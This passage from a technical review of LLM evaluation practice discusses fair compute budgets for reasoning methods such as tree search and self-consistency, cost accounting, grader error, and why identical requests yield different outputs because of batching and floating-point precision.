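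Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, ask experimenters to state how they treat invalid answers, how they break ties and what they submit when no reply is valid. These details can decide the result, but published descriptions of methods often omit them.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then chose one of the three to submit. Of the 500 submissions, 376 were correct, compared with 419 when the models made a single attempt, so the extra computation seemed to have made them worse.

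Most of the losses, however, came from cases where the selection step returned no usable choice. Yang and colleagues rescored the same programs with a fallback that submits the first nonempty program when the model fails to choose. The total rose to 437, which turned a loss of 8.6 percentage points into a gain of 3.6 without any new model calls.

They added the fallback after seeing the results, which is usually a reason for suspicion. It is less suspicious here because most engineers would include this precaution from the start, but a new set of tasks would give a less biased estimate.

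The same repair doesn't work where the missing reply is a plan. In tasks that required operating simulated apps, a planning or selection step failed in 159 of MiniMax M2.5's 160 attempts. Its near-zero score reflects trouble with the required format, so it can't show whether choosing among several plans would help.

### One prompt for all, or the best for each

Researchers disagree about whether methods should share prompts and settings or each use the ones that work best for it. ReasonBENCH leans towards sharing. It reuses the original papers' prompts where they exist, and gives several methods the same prompt when the task format allows.

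If all methods share a prompt, none can win just because someone spent more time on its wording. Sharing also takes little effort and makes the comparison easy for others to repeat. But whoever wrote the prompt had a particular model and procedure in mind, and it may suit others badly.

The case for tuning is that users do it. Someone who wants to deploy tree search will adjust its prompts until it works, so its score with a poor prompt matters little. Using one setting for every task will also understate some methods, because some settings suit only some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones and found that different tasks benefited from different ways of using computation.

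Nobody knows when to stop searching for the best prompt and settings for each method. Direct answering has only one prompt to improve, while tree search has a proposal prompt, a rating prompt, the number of ratings and the number of states to keep, so the same number of trials covers much less of what could be adjusted in tree search.

Tuning only one's own method is hard to defend, and it can raise that method's reported score by chance alone. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good prompts, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.8 points. An equally good competing method that gets only one prompt and one run will therefore trail by about 3.8 points on average.

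Part of the remedy is to tune on questions outside the test set. Hariri and colleagues require experimenters to set all adjustable values using such data. Yang and colleagues excluded every task that a model had seen during development, and fixed their 350 test tasks before running any method. The other part is to give each method the same tuning budget, such as twenty prompts or a fixed sum of money.

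In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that the default rating prompt for Tree of Thoughts worked poorly with GPT-3.5, so they replaced it with one that gave much better results. Tree of Thoughts still lost to self-consistency by a considerable margin. This result is more convincing because they had improved the losing method's prompt.

The dispute matters less if an experimenter reports results with both shared and tuned prompts. If two methods rank in the same order with both, as the top two did in ReasonBENCH, readers don't need to settle the dispute to compare them.

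### Calls, tokens, money and time

Budgets raise a similar problem, because there are several ways to measure them. Wang and colleagues distinguish three. The simplest is the number of calls. The second is the number of tokens, t = n_I + n_O, where n_I counts the tokens in the prompts and n_O those in the replies. The third is money:

c = α_1 n_I + α_2 n_O

Here α_1 and α_2 are the provider's prices for input and output. Output usually costs several times as much.

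These measures can rank methods differently. The following table shows what nine of the ReasonBENCH methods used on GPT-4.1 Nano with the original prompts, as multiples of what direct answering used. The detailed cost figures omit Reflexion.

| Method | Average score | Money | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.134 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 0.279 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Self-consistency | 0.227 | 13 | 12 |
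| ReAct | 0.304 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 0.095 | 19 | 11 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.415 | 81 | 46 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 0.336 | 92 | 41 |
| Reasoning via Planning | 0.371 | 99 | 33 |
| Fleet of Agents | 0.455 | 60 | 32 |

Reasoning via Planning costs the most money, but breadth-first Tree of Thoughts generates the most text. ReAct and self-consistency cost about the same, even though self-consistency generates nearly three times as many tokens. Input probably accounts for more of ReAct's cost, since each new prompt contains the results of earlier actions.

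Users care about money, but prices change. Yang and colleagues compared several attempts per problem by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a single attempt by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems at $0.103 each. Flash solved 50 with a three-way vote, at $0.144 each, so there was no reason to use it at that price. But DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, and at $0.072, voting with Flash becomes a reasonable choice for someone who can accept a few more errors. If a paper reports input and output tokens separately, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

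Time differs from tokens and money because calls can run in parallel. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting time separately instead of combining it with either.

Methods with the same spending limit can also spend different amounts. Yang and colleagues gave two methods the same limit, four times the allowance for a single attempt. On the mathematics problems, Flash cost $0.176 per problem when it wrote three answers and chose one, but $0.096 when it criticised and revised its first answer. Papers should report both the limit and the amount each method used.

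### Tree search and voting at equal cost

How many votes should self-consistency get in a fair comparison with tree search? Take the Game of 24 puzzle from earlier, where breadth-first Tree of Thoughts made 11 proposal calls and 204 rating calls. Suppose a proposal has 200 tokens of input and 120 of output, and a rating has 250 and 50. The search then uses

- input: 11 × 200 + 204 × 250 = 53,200 tokens
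- output: 11 × 120 + 204 × 50 = 11,520 tokens

Suppose also that one chain of thought has 400 tokens of input, because of its worked examples, and 150 of output. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's peak prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the number of votes would be:

| What is held equal | Tree search | One chain of thought | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 215 | 1 | 215 |
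| All tokens | 64,720 | 550 | 117 |
| Money | $0.0298 | $0.0003 | 99 |
| Output tokens | 11,520 | 150 | 76 |

So "equal budget" could mean from 76 to 215 votes. If the provider returns several samples per request and counts the prompt only once, the search uses 30,720 tokens, which is enough for 202 votes.

Voting can finish much sooner than the search because its calls can all run at once, while the search has to propose and then rate in each of three rounds. If every call took two seconds, the vote would take about two seconds and the search at least twelve.

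More votes don't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues assume that each problem has a fixed probability p of being answered correctly in a single attempt. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that a majority is correct approaches 1 if p is above one half, and 0 if it is below. A vote that picks the most common answer, even without a majority, can succeed with a smaller p when the wrong answers are scattered, but its accuracy also levels off once each problem's most common answer is clear. Someone who tests only one budget could easily miss this, so it is better to plot scores over a range of budgets.

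In the Game of 24, voting is also an unnecessarily weak baseline. Anyone can check whether an expression makes 24, so one could submit the first valid expression instead of counting votes. A tree search that beats voting may not beat this method. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, which is GPT-4's score with chain of thought, 117 attempts would solve a puzzle with probability 1 − 0.96^117, or about 99%. The real figure would be lower because the successes probably fall mostly on the easier puzzles.

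### What budget-matched studies have found

The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues did much to establish this kind of comparison. They allowed about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and compared self-consistency with more elaborate methods on models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of these methods was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and answer each other's arguments. A debate with six agents and three rounds takes 18 calls, so the natural baseline is a vote over about 18 independent answers.

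Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five main datasets and roughly equalled them on the fifth, HotpotQA. Debate answers became less varied with every round, which may be why further rounds added little. On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts lost to self-consistency when both used GPT-3.5, but it won by a wide margin with GPT-4, even after Wang and colleagues accounted for its budget. Both models are now old, so these results are best read as evidence that an unmatched budget can make one method appear better than another.

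Later studies have often matched budgets incompletely. Of the eleven studies that Yang and colleagues list, seven used a model to evaluate or select answers, but only two of those seven counted these calls toward the budget. In the tree search above, leaving out the rating calls would reduce the count from 215 to 11.

In the experiments, every model call counts toward the compute budget. The results depend heavily on the kind of task. In programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the example tests in the task description raised the average by 6.2 points over a single attempt, with 31 gains and no losses. In mathematics, writing three answers and having the model choose one added 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.7. In the app tasks, none of the methods raised the average.

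They also tested whether having the model choose an answer was worth the extra cost. On the same 292 sets of three mathematics answers, the model's choice was correct for 186 and a simple vote for 182. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the benefit of the model's choice is uncertain, and voting cost 12 to 21% less. For programming, selecting with the example tests was clearly better than asking the model. The tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 437 for the model's choice with the fallback.

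Hariri and colleagues have proposed a general standard for measuring test-time scaling, the practice of spending more computation when a model answers. They divide the total cost like this:

C_total = C_gen + C_eval

C_gen is the compute used to generate the candidate answers. C_eval is the compute used for everything done with them, including verifiers, judges, decisions about when to stop, and the final selection. Warm-up and discarded attempts also count. Two methods that generate the same number of samples can therefore use different amounts of compute. For example, if one method counts votes over 20 answers and another has a judge compare every pair, the second makes 190 additional comparisons.

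They also separate experiments that compare selection rules on the same stored answers from experiments that compare whole systems, with each method generating its own answers. Only the second kind can measure how much computation a method saves by stopping early, because in the first kind all the answers have already been generated.

Others have tried to capture how score changes with compute in a single metric. *ARISE* (2025), for example, penalises a model for questions where more compute makes its answer worse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that the raw score is fine, given a reasonable budget, if it hardly changes with compute, but that the metric has to account for compute if using more brings large gains.

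### Costs and effort in ReasonBENCH

The ReasonBENCH experiments cost $722.90 in total. On GPT-4.1 Nano, an average run cost half a cent with direct answering and 53 cents with Reasoning via Planning. The most expensive tenth of the runs accounted for 43% of the spending on methods.

For users of GPT-4.1 Nano who could switch models, switching was usually a better use of money than adding a reasoning method. Apart from chain of thought, every method that cost more than about a cent per run scored lower than at least one other model that used a direct prompt and cost no more.

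Potamitis and colleagues also introduced a measure called joint failure. A run is a joint failure if its score is below the median for the task and its cost is above the median. The rate was 43.3% for Graph of Thoughts, 41.3% for Reasoning via Planning and 12.8% for Fleet of Agents. Direct answering and chain of thought had no joint failures.

The last result is weak evidence that direct answering works well, because a method that never costs more than the median can't have a joint failure, however bad its answers are. Direct answering scored below the median in 83.9% of its runs. Joint failure rates also depend on the thresholds. Under a stricter definition, which counts a run only if it scores below direct answering's average and costs more than Reasoning via Planning's, the rate for Graph of Thoughts drops from 43.3% to zero. Joint failure is a useful warning that an expensive run can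 also be a poor one, but it shouldn't decide which method is best.

Some models reason before they answer and let the user choose how much. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three of them, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, ten times at each effort setting. Output tokens rose with each increase in effort, but the differences in score between settings stayed within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that more effort reliably increases cost without improving quality.

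That claim is too general, because a difference that ten runs can't detect may still exist, and these six tasks may offer little room for improvement. More effort can evidently help a lot on hard mathematics. Hariri and colleagues tested another model, gpt-oss-20b, on 186 competition mathematics problems, sampling 80 replies per problem and using a verifier to choose one. The chosen reply was correct for 58% of the problems at low effort, 76% at medium and 82% at high.

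### Did the output limits cut off long reasoners?

Limiting the length of each reply may also hide the benefit of longer reasoning. ReasonBENCH set standard limits of 200 tokens for the Game of 24 and HumanEval, 300 for SciBench, HotpotQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and 800 for sonnets. For newer models, it raised the limits as needed for replies to finish.

They clearly raised the limits for DeepSeek R1, because its replies averaged 3,822 tokens, which would be impossible under the standard limits. It is unclear whether they raised them far enough. R1 had the lowest average score of the twelve models in the main table, 0.23, and scored zero on sonnets in all ten runs. A model of its ability could probably write fourteen rhyming lines with three given words at least some of the time, so its replies may have been cut off, or the parser may have failed to find the poem. Readers can't tell without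 a count of the replies that reached the limit, so R1's low score is weak evidence about its ability to reason.

Even very high limits can matter. Hariri and colleagues allowed 81,920 tokens per reply, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort replies still reached the limit, while none of its low-effort replies did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that fixed budgets can understate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones, which benefit more from additional computation.

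Token limits on each reply can also distort comparisons between methods. On the Game of 24, chain of thought must fit its whole solution into 200 tokens, while Tree of Thoughts can use up to 200 for each proposal and each rating. A tight limit therefore favours methods that divide the work into small pieces. GPT-4.1 Nano's direct replies averaged 216 tokens over the six tasks, whose standard limits average 350, so some replies may have come close to the limit.

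Yang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by allowing up to 131,072 tokens for each attempt at a mathematics or programming task. Experimenters with less money can set a lower limit if they report the share of replies that reach it. If that share differs much between two methods, the comparison needs a higher limit.

### Charging for stored replies

Experimenters often store model replies so that several methods can use them. This saves money, but it can make a method look cheaper than it is.

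Suppose self-consistency samples five chains of thought at one cent each. A second method uses the same five chains, then pays two cents for a model to choose the best one. The experimenter spends seven cents in total. If each method is charged only for the new calls made when it runs, the recorded costs depend on the order. If self-consistency runs first, it costs five cents and the second method costs two. If the second method runs first, it costs seven cents and self-consistency costs nothing.

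A fair comparison charges each method for every call it would have made if run alone. Self-consistency is then charged five cents and the other method seven, whichever runs first. Yang and colleagues calculate cost this way and call it the logical cost. This calculation requires knowing whether each reply was newly generated, reused or merged with an identical request, which ReasonBENCH's software records.

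Some saved calls are due to the method itself. If Tree of Thoughts reaches the same leftover numbers by two routes and reuses the first rating, it would save that call even when run alone. The sample command in the package from Potatmitis and colleagues includes a `value_cache` option, apparently for this purpose. Two implementations of the same search could make quite different numbers of calls if only one used such a cache.

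*FEval-TTC* (Rumiantsev, Zhang and Pal, 2025) extends the idea of stored replies by providing 40 chains of thought per question, each with its extracted answer, token count and dollar cost. Researchers can use these to compare voting rules without calling a model, and later price changes don't affect the results. The collection can't support a tree search, however, because it doesn't include the continuations of partial solutions that a search needs.

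### Noise from the grader

A method's compute budget should include calls to a model that selects an answer during an attempt, but not calls to a model that grades the final answer, because grading is part of the measurement rather than the method. The grading model's mistakes still affect the score.

Suppose a method answers a share a of the questions correctly. The grader marks a share m of the correct answers wrong and a share f of the wrong answers right. The expected score is then

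a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, a method that answers 10% of the questions correctly will score 14% on average, and one that answers 20% correctly will score 23%. These errors raise both scores and shrink the gap from 10 points to 9.

If the grader's errors vary at random from one grading to the next, they also add to the run-to-run variance. On ReasonBENCH's 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a grader with a 5% error rate would produce a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 50), or 3.1 percentage points, even if the method gave identical answers every time. Grading one stored set of answers several times would measure this variance and take little compute.

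A consistent grader can still be biased. When Yang and colleagues regraded their mathematics answers with another grader, the totals rose from 186 to 194 for the model's choice and from 182 to 189 for voting. The model's choice still scored higher, but changing the grader shifted the totals by more than the difference between the two methods.

Graders may also be more accurate on some models' replies than on others'. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6 score mathematics solutions without seeing the correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect reply from gpt-oss, it would score the correct one higher about 88% of the time, compared with only 74% for replies from Qwen3.6 itself.

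## Seeds, temperature zero and why identical requests get different answers

A method can score differently when rerun, even with the same model, prompts, parser and budget. Experimenters often fix a seed or set the temperature to zero to prevent this, but on most servers neither is enough, because the token probabilities can still change between requests. A fixed seed only repeats the random draws, and a temperature of zero only removes them.

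### What a seed fixes

A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same seed.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain token sampling as a lookup. The software lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number u from that range, and picks the token whose segment contains u. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, their segments run from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces u = 0.4995, the software picks the first token.

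Suppose the server computes the first token's probability as 0.499 on the next run. The seed still produces 0.4995, but that number now falls in the second segment, so the software picks a different token.

Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, sample in another way that has the same weakness. They add random noise to each token's score and take the highest total:

token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T × g_i)

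Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i (the model's raw score for it, before conversion to probabilities), T is the temperature, and g_i is the noise. The seed determines the noise but not the logits.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated text on one machine and recomputed each token on another, using the same preceding text and the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens matched, but a single mismatch is enough to change a reply. If 2% of tokens mismatched independently, a 200-token reply would match in full only about 2% of the time. If 0.1% did, it would do so 82% of the time.

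### The other generators in an experiment

A seed sent with a model request affects only that request. An experiment usually has other sources of randomness as well:

- Item selection. The software may draw 100 questions from a larger collection, or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question.
- The search's own choices. Fleet of Agents resamples its population at random, and a tree search may break ties at random.
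- Tools. Code that a method writes and runs may draw random numbers or read the clock.
- The order of parallel requests. If several requests share one generator, the next number goes to whichever request asks first.

When simultaneous requests share a random number generator, their timing can change the replies even if the seed is fixed. Suppose the generator's first two numbers are 0.2 and 0.7, and requests A and B run at the same time. In one run A draws first and gets 0.2. In the next, a short delay lets B draw first, so A gets 0.7 and both replies may change. Giving each request its own generator solves this. The experimenter can compute each generator's seed from the run's seed, the puzzle number and the call's position in the search.

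Each purpose also needs its own random number generator. If the generator that picks the puzzles is also used in the search, a method that draws more numbers will get different puzzles from then on. Python and the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch each have their own generator, so seeding one does not seed the others.

### Why the order of addition matters

At temperature zero, the software picks tokens without random draws, so the seed has no effect on that step. Identical requests can still get different replies, but only because rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes the model's scores vary.

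Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, illustrates rounding with a format that keeps three significant digits. In this format, add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding 4 again gives 1230.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the bracket gives 8. The total is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The same three numbers give two different sums when grouped differently, because floating-point addition is not associative. He also added eight floating-point numbers, four values and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program returned 102 different results, all close to zero.

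Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse spacing between numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart. The spacing in FP16, another 16-bit format, is an eighth of that. FP32 uses 32 bits, and its spacing is 65,536 times smaller than that of BF16.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A model adds up thousands of products to compute each logit, so the logits also contain rounding errors. These errors make no practical difference for most tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

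The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which follows from how software turns logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the first has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2))

A small change δ in the difference between the logits changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.04, a probability of 0.5 moves by one percentage point, while a probability of 0.99 moves by 0.04 percentage points. Rounding therefore changes p most when p is near 0.5.

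In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% with one hardware and software configuration. With another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its lead, so the model wrote "know" the first time and "have" the second.

A flip like this can be harmless, but it can also change everything that follows. For example, a model may be trying to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 10 in a single reply. It has written "10", and the minus and division signs are almost tied as the next token. In one run, it picks the minus sign, writes 10 − 4 = 6 and goes on to reach 24. In the other, it picks the division sign and writes 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The remaining numbers can't make 24, so the model either gives a wrong answer or spends many more tokens backtracking.

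Longer replies are more likely to differ between identical requests. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of changing between runs, a 200-token reply has a 2% chance of at least one change, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a 63% chance. But a model that reasons at length may notice and correct a bad step, so different text does not always lead to a different answer.

### Batch invariance

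A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between two identical requests is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, and the processor adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which He quotes as an example of an incomplete account.

He's objection is partly experimental. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical to the last bit, even though the cores worked in parallel and the numbers were rounded. Some GPU programs add results in the order they arrive, but the calculation of the next token normally avoids this. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces exactly the same outputs.

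The user, however, controls only one of those requests:

1. The server collects the requests that are waiting and processes them together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on traffic.
2. The kernel, the GPU routine for one operation, divides the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each row among several cores and then add their partial sums.
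3. Splitting changes the order of addition. In the three-digit format, one core adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230. Two cores taking half the row each get 1230 and 8, which add up to 1240.
4. The changed sum shifts the logits slightly, and a near-tied token may flip.

A server is batch-invariant if its output for a request does not depend on which other requests it processes at the same time. Most servers are not batch-invariant, and their outputs look random to users, who can't see the other requests. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem, which is another reason why parallel GPU cores can't be the whole explanation.

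To see how much this matters, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the versions diverged later. When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same.

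This is strong evidence for that server, since one change removed all the variation, but it covers only one prompt and one model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation, but it cites He's post for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

Making a kernel batch-invariant means always adding the numbers for one request in the same order. Only three kinds of operation need changes: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention is the hardest because its sums grow with the text. A fast kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of blocks to use more. He fixes the block size instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three blocks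 of 256 and one of 232.

### Expert routing and hardware

Mixture-of-experts models can also depend on the batch in another way. They send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If an expert has room for only so many tokens at once, other people's requests can affect where a token goes, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. Hydari and Iqbal add that the routing is not a random draw, so the same batch can produce the same routing every time. This design does not rule out exact repetition, since He got 1,000 identical replies from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model.

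Changing the hardware also changes the arithmetic, because different GPU types use different kernels and splitting a model across more GPUs changes how partial sums are combined. Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same output on another type of GPU or with another version of the software. This matters for anyone repeating a published experiment, since they may well have different machines.

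It is less clear which settings cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones. Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on one accelerator at a time, with batches of 2 to 16, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different configurations, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32. Neither result gives a safe batch size for other systems.

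### The precision study

Yuan and colleagues measured what all this does to benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. This table shows the standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns are in percentage points, and the length columns are in tokens:

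| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two models, which reason at length before they answer, varied far more than the other two. The study's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These are standard deviations, so the highest and lowest values were further apart. With 12 scores and a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst scores must differ by at least 17 points.

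A standard deviation of 9.15 points on 30 problems is about what we would expect if the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on every run, which would give √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. Greedy decoding apparently made this model's score no steadier than random sampling would have. The 9.15-point figure is rough, with a standard error of about 2 points, because it comes from only 12 configurations. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

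Individual replies varied on MATH500 too, even though the average was fairly stable. More than 90% of the problems got different replies from different configurations in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. The order of addition still matters in FP32, but the errors are so small that they rarely change which token is chosen.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision adds variation when the temperature is above zero, so experiments in BF16 need more runs. The evidence is weaker here. They averaged 16 sampled runs on AIME for each of six configurations, and the standard deviations across configurations were all at most 1.9 points. Random sampling alone could produce that much variation, since the average of 16 runs on 30 problems, each with a 50% chance of success, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 64 runs, the model with the largest spread under greedy decoding varied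 more in FP32 than in BF16.

A simpler explanation is that rounding differences make two runs with the same seed diverge, and they then behave like runs with different seeds. This would prevent exact repetition but add little to the error of an average over many seeds.

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time. To reduce memory use, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, a modification of vLLM. It stores the model's weights in BF16, converts the weights needed for each matrix multiplication to FP32 just beforehand, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. The arithmetic is still in the slower format, so LayerCast probably saves much less time than memory.

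The conference version of the study has a more sober title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

### What the remedies cost

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, so a laboratory can repeat its own run exactly, regardless of server traffic. Higher precision lets the order vary but reduces the rounding errors, which helps another laboratory with different GPUs get nearly the same replies.

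| Remedy | What it achieves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Identical replies under any traffic, on the same hardware and software | 42 seconds for a test that normally took 26 |
| FP32 throughout | Nearly all replies identical across batch sizes, GPU types and GPU counts | About twice the memory and time |
| LayerCast | Nearly the same stability as FP32 | 34% less memory than FP32 |

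The first slowdown figure comes from He's test, which generated 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. An earlier version of his code took 55 seconds, and improving the attention kernel cut this to 42. He had done little to optimise the code, so these September 2025 figures reflect a first attempt rather than a permanent slowdown. SGLang, another open-source serving program, now has its own deterministic mode based on He's work. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang and the deterministic version of vLLM have reduced the overhead but still run noticeably slower than normal.

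LLM-42 instead uses an approach called verify-and-rollback. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them with a calculation that always adds numbers in the same order. If a token fails the check, the system goes back to that point and continues from the corrected token. Checking is faster than generating because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it is three to five times faster. The total overhead depends on how many requests need exact repetition and how often the system has to go back.

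By He's figures, ten deterministic runs take as long as 16 ordinary ones. If the goal is only a precise average score, the 16 ordinary runs are better, because their standard error is about 21% smaller. Someone looking for a bug may accept the extra time to get two runs that match exactly.

### What commercial providers offer

Researchers who use a commercial model can't change its kernels or precision. They have only the controls in the provider's API, which are weaker.

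According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed parameter and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each reply that identifies the configuration behind it. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. If the fingerprint changes during an experiment, the provider has changed something that could affect the results. An unchanged fingerprint doesn't rule out different outputs, because the batch can vary while the configuration stays the same.

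Potatmitis and colleagues list OpenAI among several providers that offer no seed parameter, which contradicts that documentation. The two statements may refer to different interfaces or dates. Before relying on a seed, an experimenter should check that the exact model and interface support it, then send the same prompt a few dozen times and count the distinct replies.

Providers can put a new model behind an old name without telling anyone. Pinning a dated version, which many providers offer, guards against this because its name should always refer to the same weights. The provider can still change the hardware, the serving software or the numerical precision.

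Such changes can distort results far more than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters back. Some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version in how it called tools. If a comparison ran one method before such a bug and another during it, the measured difference between the methods would include the bug's effect.

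ReasonBENCH shows how hard this is to document. Potamitis and colleagues say they list the specific model snapshots they used, but their table gives only general names such as "GPT-5 mini", without dates. They also reached DeepSeek R1 and two other models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. Unless they fixed the host, runs attributed to one model may have come from several installations.

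With an open-weight model, a researcher can check whether the host is running it with the right settings. Karvonen and colleagues propose running a trusted copy of the model on the host's text with the same seed. At each position, the copy computes which token it would have chosen and how far the host's token fell short of it. Rounding produces occasional small gaps, while a wrong setting produces more or larger ones. From 300 tokens of output, the method could reliably detect a model compressed to 4 bits. At temperature zero it needs no seed, so it also works with hosts that don't offer one.

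The check is less sensitive when the hardware differs. For one mixture-of-experts model, ordinary differences between two types of GPU made it hard to detect that a host had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

### Does the spread in ReasonBENCH come from sampling?

Potatmitis and colleagues tested whether lowering the temperature makes the scores of reasoning methods vary less. They ran Fleet of Agents, ReAct and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts on GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using the Game of 24, SciBench and sonnet writing. The sonnet scores of Fleet of Agents and ReAct never varied, so two of the nine combinations of method and task were uninformative. In the other seven, scores at temperature zero were spread about as widely as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely.

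They conclude that random token choice is not the main cause of the spread. They name batching, other infrastructure effects, expert routing and the methods' own randomness as possible causes, and leave separating them to future work.

The experiment shows that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make these methods repeatable, but it does not show that sampling is unimportant at 0.7. Either sampling or rounding may be enough to make runs diverge. Sampling can change a run's path at almost any token. With sampling off, rounding can still change the path when the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied. The final scores may be equally scattered in both cases, because the scatter depends mainly on how uncertain it is that the method will solve each puzzle once its path has changed.

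The methods' own randomness makes the result still harder to interpret. Potatmitis and colleagues did not fix seeds across runs, so the random resampling in Fleet of Agents could make its scores vary even on a deterministic server. ReAct makes no such draws, so it is the least confounded test of the three, but it has only two informative combinations.

Temperature zero can also change how well a method works. In Tree of Thoughts, for example, it usually makes the three ratings of each partial solution the same, so random errors no longer cancel out. This could explain why some spreads grew, though nobody has tested it.

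Finding the cause would require an open-weight model on a server the experimenter controls. The first step is to fix the seeds for the search and the sampling, the order of requests and the kernels. Repeated runs should then give identical scores, and if they don't, the software has a hidden source of randomness. The experimenter can then let one factor vary at a time. If returning to ordinary kernels alone restores most of the spread at temperature zero, rounding is sufficient to explain it. If only varying the search's seed restores it, the spread comes from the method.

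### Is determinism the right goal?

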